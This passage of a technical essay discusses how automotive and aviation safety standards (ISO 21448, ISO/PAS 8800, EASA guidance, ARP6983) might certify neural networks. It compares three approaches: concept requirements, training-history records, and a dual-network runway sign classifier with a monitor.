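The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a software bug or a broken chip, and requires a safety case. The standard divides software into units, and a concept layer could extend this division to the inside of a network, although $g$ would still be a very large unit.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification is incomplete or the system performs poorly in some situations. One example is a network that runs as programmed but misses a construction symbol because there is snow on the sign. The standard calls the snow a triggering condition. A concept list that omits "pointing down" would be an insufficiency of the specification. ISO 21448 also has engineers set acceptance criteria for each safety goal and divide them among subsystems such as perception. Concept requirements could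 extend this division by one level.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448. It was published in December 2024, after Costa de Araujo and colleagues had written their paper. They expected it to require an argument, made with sufficient confidence, that an AI function meets its requirements. In their view, the existing standards gave too little guidance on how to make such an argument for machine learning. They propose concepts as their own way to fill this gap and do not claim that any of the three standards requires intermediate concepts. An assessor could accept concept requirements as evidence, but engineers should not present them as an ISO requirement.

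### What the aviation guidance asks for

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing down what it expects. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning covers Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, which work in a team with them. EASA applies this guidance to individual projects through special conditions. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's 2024 notice about a research project, says the project's findings will support a rulemaking task on AI.

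In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise the guidance from the viewpoint of aircraft and equipment makers. For traceability, EASA wants a record of how engineers produced each version of a model, from the raw data through the training runs to the deployed network. This record helps engineers find the cause of an anomaly, but it does not link weights to functions.

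For explainability, EASA distinguishes what pilots need to understand from what developers and certifiers need in order to justify the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list more interpretable architectures as one way to achieve this, alongside heatmaps and rule extraction. A concept bottleneck would count as one, though they don't mention it. EASA expects further safety measures where engineers cannot fully explain a model, so a black-box $g$ would probably need some.

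EASA will initially accept machine learning only where the learned parts do not need Level A or B, the two most demanding assurance levels. Putting a learned component inside a larger system does not by itself justify a lower level for that component. Named concepts would therefore not make a network acceptable for the most critical functions.

The US standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Their slides for a meeting at the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft, which covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, up to Level C. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, so the details may change.

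According to the slides, nobody can directly trace a machine-made low-level design to functional needs, so under the draft, engineers set system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with their data processing, assured as a single unit. The slides do not mention intermediate concepts, but this definition leaves room for them. Engineers could make $g$ the constituent and write $f$ as conventional software. DO-178C would then apply to $f$ as usual, and each concept requirement would be a requirement on an output of the constituent. This arrangement would not work if $f$ were also produced by training.

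The FAA works project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will require applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Its first agreed method covers a small Level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. An assessor can therefore accept a network without named concepts when a pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

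### Tracing the history of the weights

Aravantinos and Diehl substitute the training data, architecture and training settings for low-level requirements. Together these determine the weights, because the settings include random seeds and the versions of software and hardware. An assessor could in principle repeat the training and check that it produces the same weights. A concept layer does not link the weights to their origin in this way.

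Engineers score each version of the network against the previous one, and Aravantinos and Diehl want that score to reflect the task. For example, it might allow mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian for a car. If the engineers change how they calculate the score, they have to check the whole chain of versions again.

This history is easy to falsify. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could submit only the final network and claim that the first attempt succeeded. They consider making developers start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but acknowledge that some designs improve only after several additions. Companies may also object to handing over a history that reveals trade secrets.

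Even an honestly recorded history shows only that the score improved. If the network learned a shortcut that works on the test images, each step would still look justified. With a requirement on the construction symbol, the assessor can ask the engineers to cover the symbol and see whether the output changes. Concept requirements thus restore tests of parts of the task, which Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme lacks because it has no low-level requirements to test.

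### Two networks and a monitor

In their earlier work, Dmitriev and colleagues used the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. A network is a fixed sequence of simple calculations, so a programmer can write code from it without further information. This satisfies the wording of DO-178C, but a reviewer cannot understand the resulting requirements. That doesn't matter at Level D, where the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements.

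At Level C it has several. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, tried to meet them with a system that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. The system could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission. Two networks with different architectures read each image independently. Different people developed them in different programming languages, using training images from different flight simulators.

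A monitor compares the results. It passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same kind of sign and the area shared by the boxes they draw around it is at least 32% of the total. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The engineers chose the 32% limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

Dmitriev and colleagues then went through 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D:

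| How they addressed the objective | Number |
|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 |
| Tested on the network model instead of the final code | 4 |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 5 |

The last group includes tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and showing that tests cover the low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues do not claim to have done either. They argue that the system can reach Level C with two Level D networks because the monitor blocks an error unless both networks make it. They also found no objectives in EASA's 2023 guidance that match these two objectives.

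An assessor has reason to question this argument. EASA's position on learned components in larger systems may not allow the lower level for each network. The argument also depends on how often both networks give the same wrong answer, but Dmitriev and colleagues report how much the networks' boxes overlap, not how often they share an error. Using different simulators makes shared errors less likely, but both sets of images are synthetic. Burton and Herd note that synthetic images reduce labelling errors but may not match the real environment. Finally, blocking an uncertain answer prevents a false warning, but it also withholds a warning the crew needs if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position.

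The traces from data to requirements are more convincing. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged images with the airport, weather, time of day and camera position, and linked each tag to a written requirement on the data. For a set of 552 images, their table lists 48 in snow and 96 in fog. The four weather tags add up to 480, so at least 72 images seem to have no weather tag. An assessor could immediately ask about these. Engineers could add concept tags to such a table and find, for example, that no image shows a construction symbol in fog.

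### Combining the three answers

| Approach | What the assessor gains | What the assessor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | Requirements on parts of the task, a decision head that can be checked in full, and a concept to examine after a failure | An explanation of how the weights compute the concepts |
| Data, architecture and training settings | A record of where the weights came from | Evidence that the network learned what the engineers intended |
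| Two networks and a monitor | Protection from some errors that nobody understands | The cause of a disagreement, and evidence that the networks rarely fail together |

Each approach covers something the others leave out, so engineers could combine them. The training record would show where the weights in $g$ came from, and a second network could catch mistakes that pass every run-time rule, such as misreading the roadwork sign as Yield.

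The combination would work better if both networks predicted concepts and the monitor compared them. For that roadwork sign, the monitor would report a disagreement about the construction symbol, and the assistant could prompt the driver to take over. The engineers could trace the event to the requirement on that symbol, which they could not do from a disagreement about the class alone. But they would need two sets of images with independent concept labels, since both networks could learn the same error if the sets shared a labelling mistake.
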